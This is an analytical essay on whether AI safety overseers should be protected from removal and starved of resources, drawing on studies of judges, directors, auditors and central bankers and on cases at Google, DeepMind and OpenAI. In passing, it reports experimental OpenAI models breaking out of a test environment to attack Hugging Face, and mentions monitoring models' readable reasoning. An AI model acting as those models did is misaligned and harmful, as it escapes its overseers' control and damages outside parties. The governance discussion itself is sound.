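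In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court went further and struck down the rule that a president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, an agency uses executive power, which the president must control, when it makes binding rules, decides cases internally or sues in federal court. A federal AI regulator would probably need most of those powers. If its commissioners refused to let a developer remove a trustee, the developer could ask the president to remove the commissioners.

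The court made an exception the same day, by five votes to four, in *Trump v. Cook*. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, kept her post while she challenged her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the majority required notice and a chance to answer the charges, perhaps only in writing, before a removal could take effect. Staying in office during the challenge probably helped her more than back pay would have. But the exception rests on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and a new AI commission would have no comparable historical precedent.

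Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority of them, to approve a removal. If the law treated a failure to act as a refusal, a president who dismissed commissioners might leave too few to approve the removal, and the overseer would stay in office. The president could then nominate friendlier commissioners, but they would need the Senate's consent.

The other possibility is to choose an authority that the president can't dismiss. Federal judges serve for life, state attorneys general answer to their own voters, and the judges of Delaware's Court of Chancery serve twelve-year terms. The Chancery judges already decide disputes over board seats within weeks or months. They have less experience judging whether an evaluator's security lapse was serious enough to end an engagement, and would probably have to rely on experts, many of whom work for AI developers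 or hope to.

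## Whether protection from removal changes how overseers act

People who want investors to be able to remove overseers expect protected overseers to object too often, while people who favour tenure expect unprotected ones to keep quiet. Researchers could in principle test both claims. They would have to measure how good the objections are as well as how often overseers object, because protection might make overseers more willing to object without improving their objections.

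Nobody seems to have published a study of either effect at an AI developer, and there are very few objections to count. When Zico Kolter testified in 2026, OpenAI's safety committee had formally asked for two delays. If protected overseers objected to one release in ten and unprotected ones to one in twenty, a researcher would need about 430 release decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The evidence therefore comes from judges, company directors, auditors and central bankers, who have made enough decisions to compare.

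### Judges who want another term

The best test comes from the European Court of Human Rights. Each member state nominates a judge, who sits on cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and needed their government's support to seek another. A reform then introduced single nine-year terms, including for judges already in office, so researchers could compare how the same judges voted before and after a change they hadn't chosen. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, report that the affected judges became less inclined to favour the states that had nominated them.

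This is fairly strong evidence on willingness, but the reform lengthened terms as well as ending reappointment, so some of the effect may come from the extra years. Judges also need work after they leave the court. Larsson and colleagues point out that a government's support often matters for getting the next prestigious post, so a single term reduces the pressure on judges but does not end it.

Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied what judges wrote under the same reform. After it, judges wrote more separate opinions, criticised the states that had appointed them more often, and paid more attention to systemic problems in a country's legal system. The last finding is one of the few that bear on quality, because an objection that identifies a recurring fault is more useful than one that gives no reasons. But it doesn't show whether the judges'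 opinions about those problems were correct.

Elected judges in Pennsylvania serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no public vote on whether they keep their jobs. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, analysed 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s and found that sentences became harsher as a judge's vote drew nearer. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly four to six weeks per case.

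Huber and Gordon argue that the judges became harsher because most voters know little about a judge's record, a single publicised case can decide the vote, and a sentence that is too light is more likely to attract attention than one that is too heavy. An AI overseer who could lose the post would face a similar imbalance that favours leniency, since investors can see what a delay costs more easily than what it prevents.

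The Pennsylvania study shows that the timing of elections influenced judges' sentences, which is hard to defend whatever the correct sentences were. It can't show which sentences were right, since judges might have been too lenient early in their terms and about right near an election.

A study of the European Union's Court of Justice complicates the case against renewable terms. The court's judges serve renewable terms and vote in secret. Hermansen and Naurin's *Shaping the bench* found that governments considered both a judge's ideology and the judge's influence on the law when deciding on reappointment. Secret voting didn't protect judges whose views their governments disliked. But the preprint adds that reappointment rates stay high because governments want effective judges. Governments can identify them partly by seeing whom the judges choose for influential positions.

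On that account, reappointment can reward competence if the people deciding can recognise it. Anthropic's trustees can probably do this better than most appointers, because they decide on one another's renewal and can see which colleagues have read the papers. They can also see which colleagues are difficult, and could decline to renew them for that reason.

All these studies concern judges who might not get another term. There is almost no data on mid-term removal because international judges are hardly ever removed. Among the 24 courts that Larsson and colleagues reviewed, most leave removal to the other judges, and six let the member states control it. The threat of removal could influence judges even if nobody carries it out, but records of dismissals would not show that effect.

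### Directors who vote no

Chinese listed companies had to disclose how individual directors voted, which boards elsewhere keep private. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao used votes from 2004 to 2012 to compare independent directors who sat on the same board and considered the same proposal, so neither the state of the company nor the merits of the proposal can explain why one objected and another didn't.

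Chinese directors with a longer career ahead of them or a more valuable reputation were more likely to dissent. Those who dissented eventually received more seats on other companies' boards and were less likely to be punished by regulators. Career worries therefore seem to have encouraged dissent in China but discouraged it in Strasbourg, probably because the Strasbourg judges needed one government's support, while a Chinese director's public dissent could impress regulators and many other companies.

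However, another study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, concluded that investors value effective oversight but that vigilant directors' careers don't benefit from it in the long run. It attributes this to controlling shareholders, who often decide who sits on Chinese boards and may prefer directors who monitor less closely.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Even if directors who dissent do get more board seats, the dissent may not be the reason, since an able director might both spot bad proposals and attract offers. Neither study compares directors who were easy to remove with those who were hard to remove. Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that job security is the only thing that makes people speak up. An overseer near retirement whom nobody can dismiss has little career incentive to object, even though objecting is safe.

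The Chinese result would apply to AI developers only if outsiders learned who had objected, because a director who objects in a closed meeting gets little credit outside it. Kolter's two delays became public because he had to testify in a lawsuit.

### Auditors and the opinions they might have given

Auditors, like AI evaluators, judge the work of companies that can replace them. Accountants call the search for a more agreeable auditor "opinion shopping". Earlier researchers looked for it by checking whether companies that changed auditors received better opinions afterwards, and found that they mostly didn't.

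Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, explained why that comparison misleads. Companies that change auditors are often in trouble, so a new auditor is likely to criticise them too. The useful comparison is with the opinion the same company would have received from its old auditor, which nobody sees and which Lennox therefore had to estimate. He first worked out how a company's finances, its previous opinion and a change of auditor affected its chance of an unfavourable opinion. He then calculated that chance for each company with and without a change of auditor, and tested whether companies tended to choose whichever option made an unfavourable opinion less likely.

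As an invented example, suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 40% chance from a new one. Switching cuts its risk by a third, though it would still get an unfavourable opinion far more often than a healthy company would. Using British data, Lennox concluded that companies did shop for favourable opinions and that it worked.

*Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees* applied the method to the United States. According to a review, the paper used a sample of 19,273 company-years from 1996 to 1998 and found that companies again succeeded at opinion shopping by changing auditors, often against the audit committee's wishes. Only about 85% of committees took part in these decisions. The sample predates 2002, when Congress strengthened audit committees. The findings are still a fair warning about the White House Accord, which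 gives board committees no express power over hiring or dismissing the auditor.

Opinion shopping on this scale makes adverse opinions rarer, but some of the opinions it prevents may have been wrong. A later study, reported by CFO, a publication for finance executives, looked at companies that went bankrupt, where an auditor's warning would clearly have helped. Among 142 of them, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received a clean opinion before bankruptcy, against 19% of the others. Misstated accounts were also more common among companies that shopped for opinions and switched auditors. The study's suggested explanation is that a new auditor is easier to pressure than an established one because it has to keep a client long enough to recover the cost of learning its business.

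The sample is small and includes only companies that failed, so it can't show how often an auditor's warning was a false alarm. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* suggests that some companies that switch may be leaving an over-anxious auditor for a more accurate one. It studied American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another between 2000 and 2015. They improved their chances of avoiding a warning that they might go out of business. But the companies that succeeded in this tended to choose offices that rarely gave such warnings to companies that survived, and their reported earnings were of higher quality than other companies'.

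That gives some support to Fried and Reiter, who worry about overseers nobody can remove. It also means a rule against dismissing auditors would protect over-anxious auditors as well as accurate ones. The two studies differ in what they count as a switch, which may explain part of the disagreement. A client that moves to another office of the same firm keeps that firm's name and reputation on the opinion.

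The number of available auditors also affects how easily a company can shop for a favourable opinion. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients. Very few organisations can now evaluate a frontier AI model, so a developer unhappy with METR has few alternatives. If states began to require audits, more firms would enter the market and opinion shopping would get easier.

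### Central bank governors and reverse causation

Governments often want lower interest rates than central bankers think wise, so economists have long asked whether governors with insecure jobs produce higher inflation. In the early 1990s Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti popularised a simple measure of central bank independence, the rate at which a country replaces its governors. They argued that it was a better guide to independence than the law in countries where governments ignored the law. Countries that replaced governors more often tended to have higher inflation.

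That correlation could run in either direction. A government may dismiss a governor who resists it and get inflation as a result, or inflation may rise for some other reason and cost the governor the job. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm's *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that inflation itself made replacement more likely. Once the analysis allowed for this, turnover was no longer significantly related to inflation. Their later paper, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), looked only at governors replaced before their legal terms ended. It found that political instability and elections mattered, which makes it harder still to separate the effects of a dismissal from those of the turmoil around it.

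In the newest large study, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) try to solve this by examining why governors left in 132 changes of governor across 28 countries between 2000 and 2024. They set aside changes that followed clear rules with no sign of political displeasure, and each of them read the news coverage of the rest. They classed 50 of the 132 changes (38%) as politically motivated. One was Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016. His predecessors over two decades had all received extensions after their first three years, but he left after a series of public attacks.

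| | Politically motivated changes | Routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 82 |
| Departing governor's average time in office | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Successors promoted from inside the bank | 30% | 52% |
| Successors with unorthodox views on monetary policy | 36% | 12% |
| Expected rise in the interest rate for each extra point of expected inflation, under the successor | about 0.5 points | about 0.7 points |

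The last row comes from surveys of professional forecasters, who expected politically chosen governors to react less to inflation. To test cause and effect, Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries in the months after a political change of governor with countries that had no change, allowing for earlier inflation, growth, exchange rates and interest rates. Interest rates fell after political changes, while inflation and economic growth rose. Long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point when the new governor was unorthodox and did not change when the new governor was orthodox.

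The effect on quality therefore seems to depend heavily on the replacement. The design is much better than counting departures, but the researchers had to judge politicians' motives from newspapers, the political changes cluster in a few countries, and the inflation estimates are quite uncertain. Their category also mixes early removal, non-renewal and the choice of a friendly successor, so it can't show how much a ban on early removal alone would achieve.

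One study of central banks found no relationship between a bank's legal independence and how often its governors left for political reasons. This suggests that a well-drafted charter may not be enough to protect governors, although the laws compared may have differed too little to show an effect, or governments may have pressed hardest where the laws were strongest. *Populism and central bank independence*, published by SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, reports that populist governments tend to weaken the bank's legal position while leaving the governor in office, which a count of dismissals would miss.

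Turnover may also do harm when it isn't politically motivated. Higgins and Qureshi (2025), in *Changes in central bank leadership and inflation dynamics*, link frequent changes of governor to more volatile inflation and estimate that policy changes from one governor to the next explain between 10% and 23% of the variation in inflation.

A future study of AI developers would have the same difficulty establishing cause. Anthropic changed the rules for ending its Trust in November 2026, as it listed its shares, raised a lot of money and came under new pressure from investors. If the trustees object more or less often in 2027, nobody will be able to attribute the difference to the rule change with much confidence. Objections could also fall because managers have learned not to propose what the trustees would refuse.

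### Staggered boards

A staggered board keeps stockholders from replacing all its directors at once. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether this helps or harms a company. In 2005 Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that staggered boards were associated with "an economically meaningful reduction" in firm value, as quoted in *Do Staggered Boards Matter for Firm Value?*. They argued that this was because protected directors and managers could do a poor job and keep their positions.

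Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, tracked companies over time as they adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no loss of value, and a gain at companies that innovated a lot or depended on close relationships with workers, customers or suppliers. They argue that protection lets a company commit to long projects. A company with a low share price has more reason to fear a takeover and so to stagger its board, which could explain Bebchuk and Cohen's result even if staggering did no damage.

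CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017) sets out the two positions. The law review article of the same name reran the analysis with explanatory variables that earlier studies had left out, and found no significant effect in either direction. Cremers and Sepe disputed that finding.

Anthropic will have a staggered board if enough of its founders leave, and the company looks a lot like the innovative companies that gained value in the 2017 study. But firm value is the wrong measure of whether protection changes how directors act. Delaying a dangerous model might be the right decision even if it lowered the share price, and the price could rise under a board that never objected to anything. None of these studies counted directors' objections.

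### A committee of five

These studies average over thousands of small decisions, whereas a safety committee at an AI developer makes a few large ones. A modest change in each member's willingness to vote for a delay can have a much larger effect on the committee's decisions. Suppose five members vote independently, three votes can delay a release, and protection makes every member ten percentage points more likely to vote for a delay, whether or not the model is dangerous. The chance of a delay could then rise by as much as 19 percentage points, depending on how likely members were to vote for one without protection.

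| | Chance that each member votes for a delay | Chance that the committee delays the release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, without protection | 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous model, with protection | 60% | 68% |
| Safe model, without protection | 10% | 1% |
| Safe model, with protection | 20% | 6% |

If five in every hundred releases are dangerous, protecting members from removal stops about one more dangerous model and delays about five more safe ones. That would be well worth it if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe and each delay lasted a few weeks, but not if the danger were a faulty feature that the company could fix after release. The example assumes that protection makes members more willing to object but no better at judging which models are dangerous. If protection also gave them time to learn the subject, they might object to fewer safe models, which would make it more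 worthwhile.

Members of the hypothetical committee also decide more independently of one another than real members would. People on a small board talk beforehand and often defer to whoever knows most. If all five followed the chair, protection from removal would raise the committee's chance of delaying a dangerous model from 50% to 60%, the same as for one person. Protecting the chair would then matter much more than protecting the other four.

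The Strasbourg result probably applies best to overseers whose renewal is controlled by one identifiable party. Apollo Research fits that description better than an Anthropic trustee does, because OpenAI can decline to extend Apollo's four-month agreement, while a trustee's renewal depends on the other trustees. A trustee therefore has more reason to worry about falling out with colleagues than with the company, although the company's founders can join with stockholders to end the Trust.

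Anthropic's trustees also serve much shorter terms than the judges in these studies. Pennsylvania judges gave lighter sentences when their next election was far away, but a trustee is never more than twelve months from renewal. Trustees would be safest objecting just after renewal, but they may not be able to choose that time because the company decides when a model is ready.

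## Whether written protection holds when money, staff or access is withdrawn

A trustee or safety chair whom nobody can dismiss still needs money, staff and information, and the company's managers usually control all three. Sceptics of removal rules think overseers mostly lose power when managers withhold these, even though they keep their titles. They would put less effort into the grounds for dismissal and more into duties to publish, rights of access that managers can't withdraw, and laws that bind the company whoever oversees it.

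### Amoral drift

The legal version of this argument borrows from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how a company can become less moral than its owners. Suppose a thousand people each own one $100 share in a clean factory. A bidder could raise the value to $110 a share by polluting, which would do $20 of harm to each shareholder. The bidder offers $105. Each shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so each sells for the extra $5. If they all sell, each ends up with the equivalent of $85, although all of them would have voted against the pollution.

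Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and questioned whether their unusual structures could resist it. An AI company can face this pressure without a takeover bidder, because staff with valuable shares can threaten to leave and an investor can offer to hire them. That was enough to defeat OpenAI's directors in 2023.

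The theory explains why a company might drift, but not how often its overseers lose. Known cases are a biased sample because outsiders hear about councils that collapse in public, but hardly ever about councils whose budgets shrink or about those that get everything they ask for.

### Google's council and DeepMind's bid

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. The council was supposed to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met.

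Google's council is the case people cite most often, but it is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. Google's managers closed it before it had given any advice, so they weren't reacting to advice they disliked. It also had no power to stop anything, so Google had little to lose by either closing or keeping it. The case does show how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only in an announcement. If Google had guaranteed the members a one-year term by contract, it would have had to defend James, negotiate her departure or pay for breaking the contract, and the other members could have gone on meeting.

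The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted much stronger protection. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years seeking a separate legal structure, of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

DeepMind never got written protection for independent oversight, so no protection failed and no overseer lost a post. The founders had most of their bargaining power before they sold the company. Afterwards they were asking Google to give up control of a company it had bought and was still funding. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Even a fully independent board would have had to ask Google for the next year's funding. The founders would have been better placed to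 ask during the sale, as Ben & Jerry's did when it got its protected directors. They would also have needed guaranteed funding for several years, in addition to the legal structure.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Inside a company, managers can reorganise a safety team without anyone's permission. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then shut the team down and said it would integrate the group more deeply into its research.

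OpenAI's promise was weak even as written. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and promises a team 20 of them over four years. If its total doubles every year, it will have 1,500 units over that time, and the team will get about 1.3% of them. A promise of 20% of each year's total would give the team 300 units. People often shorten OpenAI's promise to "20% of its compute", which sounds like a share of each year's total.

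A more recent, disputed case is OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

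Both accounts describe specialists working in separate areas, and they disagree mainly about whether those specialists are still a team. Spreading experts among the people who build the models might help, because they would hear about problems sooner. The risk is that nobody is left whose job is to assess those problems together. An outsider can't tell which has happened without knowing how many people still work on the assessments, who signs them and whether that person can delay a model.

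A few weeks earlier, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization*, reported on a plan to replace the previous head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety. One person in both roles can settle disputes between research and safety quickly, but also privately.

Neither team was an independent overseer, but the part-time members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depend on teams like these to tell them which models are dangerous. Managers could weaken the committee by reorganising the teams that brief it, without changing its members or formal powers.

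### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

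*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what came before. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which it said revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was also working for METR on the Hugging Face logs. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

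Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, published on 8 October as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. They said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that Korbak had been following policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.

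OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express, which quotes the statement in full. They also said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company had already written in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story.

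| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | They broke the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator | The reasons were a pretext; nobody put them in writing | The investigation file |
| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, though this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The policy in force that summer, and whether colleagues did the same |
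| The leak about Astra | Suspected a leak through Greenblatt; the public statement doesn't accuse the three of it | They weren't the source; Greenblatt denies it too | Records of who opened the design documents |
| Wang and an executive's inbox | The access itself wasn't a problem | She was told it was why she was fired, though she had asked for its removal and reported opening a sensitive email | Her requests to the IT department, and what she was told at the meeting |

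Nobody disputes the dismissals, the phone checks or the use of Signal. No court, regulator or outside investigator seems to have published a finding on the motive. The three researchers' strongest point is the lack of a written charge, since they can't rebut an accusation they haven't seen. OpenAI can fairly reply that employers seldom publish personnel files and may face legal trouble if they do. But it could have given the researchers its reasons privately, and they say it didn't.

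Safety advocacy alone doesn't explain the choice of these three very well. Their letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, so if OpenAI were dismissing people for that, it would have had hundreds of candidates. The three stand out for their close work with outsiders and with the company's most sensitive designs. This fits both accounts, because an employee who shares secrets with an outside group and one who presses too hard for outside scrutiny would come under suspicion in much the same way.

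In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers from the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that this case differed in that Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which act he was fired for, so the public could at least argue about it.

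On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. A letter from individual members isn't a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

### Why overseers need employees who can talk

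The three researchers were not independent overseers. They worked for the managers whose models they examined, had no vote on releases, and could lose their jobs for ordinary reasons such as breaking a confidentiality rule. A rule that directors or trustees can be removed only for cause wouldn't have covered them, and a company can't give every researcher a trustee's protection.

Their case matters to overseers because overseers get most of their information from employees. The House letter says that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that warning never reached the Safety and Security Committee, the committee could not have acted on it, however secure Zico Kolter's post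 as chair was.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Outsiders can't measure this, because conversations that don't happen leave no record. But if employees don't know which contact with METR OpenAI considered unacceptable, the cautious choice is to have less contact, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals that it can't publish.

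The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or sharply cut evaluators' access. OpenAI kept METR and gave it two of the assessments agreed in November, both centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

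The fear about access looks better founded. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

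A company has good reasons to control who discusses its designs with visitors. But this rule is hardest on the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, those with concerns that managers haven't acted on, because they would have to raise them in front of the same managers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. Kolter receives the same information as OpenAI's directors, so he should see the company's reports.

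### Safeguards for each case

Advocates of access rights usually mention four protections: a fixed budget, a right to information, a ban on dissolving the overseeing body, and publication. Each would have helped in some of these cases but not in others.

| Case | Safeguard most likely to have changed the outcome | How a company could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's council | A ban on dissolution for the members' first term | Keep the council and never ask it anything |
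| DeepMind's bid | A separate structure with several years' funding, agreed in the 2014 sale | Wait until the money runs out |
| The Superalignment team | A fixed share of each year's computing power, which someone outside the company checks | Count ordinary research as safety work |
| The preparedness team | Notice to the safety committee and a published explanation before any reorganisation | Keep the team's name and move its people |
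| The three dismissals | Written reasons to the safety committee, and a rule on what staff may tell evaluators | Cite security and withhold the details |

A ban on dissolving the Superalignment team wouldn't have saved its work if managers had given it too little computing power. Google's council needed a decision to keep it going, so a budget wouldn't have helped. Publication burdens the company least. In the preparedness case, a published list of names and responsibilities might have settled most of the dispute in a day by showing what had changed.

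The most useful safeguard against the disputed dismissals would have been a short rule, written before the Hugging Face investigation started, that named the approved channels, the topics staff could discuss with METR, and the person to ask in doubtful cases. Korbak would then have known whether he could use Signal, and OpenAI could have cited the rule he broke. When an employee is a named contact for an evaluator, the committee could also receive the evidence before a dismissal takes effect, while the company suspends the employee's access. The committee would not need a veto, but managers would have to explain the dismissal to someone who isn't their subordinate. If the charge were sound, this would delay the dismissal by only a few days.

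### Whether a written rule changes anything

Defenders of formal rules argue that a rule forces a company to take a recorded step, such as a vote or a written refusal, which makes pressure harder to apply and easier to see. They don't claim that rules make pressure impossible. DeepMind's founders had no such rule, so their talks went on for years and the public learned of them from a newspaper only after they ended.

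Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is the best recent test of written protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights that let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, including by commenting on redactions. By 4 December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was saying publicly that OpenAI hadn't given the promised access and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access and trying to influence decisions during the talks. Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

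Apollo had the right to discuss limits on its access, and it complained in the third week of a four-month project, early enough for OpenAI to widen the access. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and breaking its contract. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI blocked something essential or the two expected different things. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold whatever it considers impractical to share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, which is broad enough to cover most refusals. A requirement to log each request and answer it in writing within five days would fix part of this, because evaluators could then publish the number of refusals and the reasons without revealing secrets.

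Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would embarrass OpenAI a little, but a company might prefer it to an adverse finding. The right to publish an evaluation's limits therefore works only if readers treat an inconclusive result as bad news.

Sceptics can fairly answer that visibility often does companies very little harm. Google closed its council in full view and carried on. They would point to the suit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November as pressure that doesn't depend on embarrassment. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The attorney general, whose budget and access no company manager can withdraw, is asking for penalties and an injunction, and has named the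 OpenAI Foundation as a defendant along with the company.

The California Attorney General sued four months after the July attack, which is quick for a government but far too slow to stop a test. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs. Proving that will take internal records and probably testimony from employees, so public law depends as much as a safety committee does on insiders who can speak.

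Removal rules and access rules depend on each other. An evaluator with a right to documents may not complain when the company fails to provide them if it can dismiss him next week. A trustee who can't be dismissed is free to complain, but the company can ignore her if she has no right to the documents.

Some overseers can enforce their own access because the company needs something from them. By Kolter's account, the Safety and Security Committee's requests for data have delayed releases without a court order. This works only when a model is waiting for the committee's approval. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental versions in a test environment, and they did harm without being released. To have the same leverage over such models, the committee would have to approve the riskiest internal tests before they start, and OpenAI's managers would have to accept slower research.

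## Choosing a successor and handing over unfinished work

Managers who choose the replacements on a safety committee may be able to get a release approved even if they can't remove any members. Suppose a committee of five votes three to two against a release, and its charter protects every member from removal. One of the three falls ill and resigns, leaving a tie. If the managers choose the replacement, the next vote will probably be three to two in favour.

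Leaving an overseer's seat empty can weaken oversight nearly as much as dismissing the overseer. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to rule, and about 3,800 cases piled up. At Anthropic in 2026, one vacancy left the Trust's appointees without a majority of the company's board.

### Who fills the seat

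In a Delaware company, the remaining directors normally choose a replacement. Section 223 of the state's corporate statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a majority of the directors still in office fill a vacancy, even if too few remain for a valid board meeting. If a class of stock elects some of the directors, the remaining directors elected by that class fill its vacancies. So after stockholders remove a director, that director's closest allies could choose the replacement. A company's charter or bylaws can change this. For example, OpenAI's charter gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors.

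Very few people can end up choosing new directors. If four directors on a board of seven resigned, two of the remaining three could fill all four seats. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223 Petitioning the Court to Fill Vacant Director Positions* describes a check in Delaware law. When the directors in office make up less than a majority of the board, stockholders with at least 10% of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. This protects ordinary investors well, but at an AI developer the investors who request the election may be the people the departed directors were there to resist.

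A director who resigns under pressure can keep some influence by choosing a future date for the resignation to take effect. According to LegalFix's *Section 223*, directors who do this can still vote on who fills their seats. A director who resigns immediately, or whom the stockholders remove, has no such vote.

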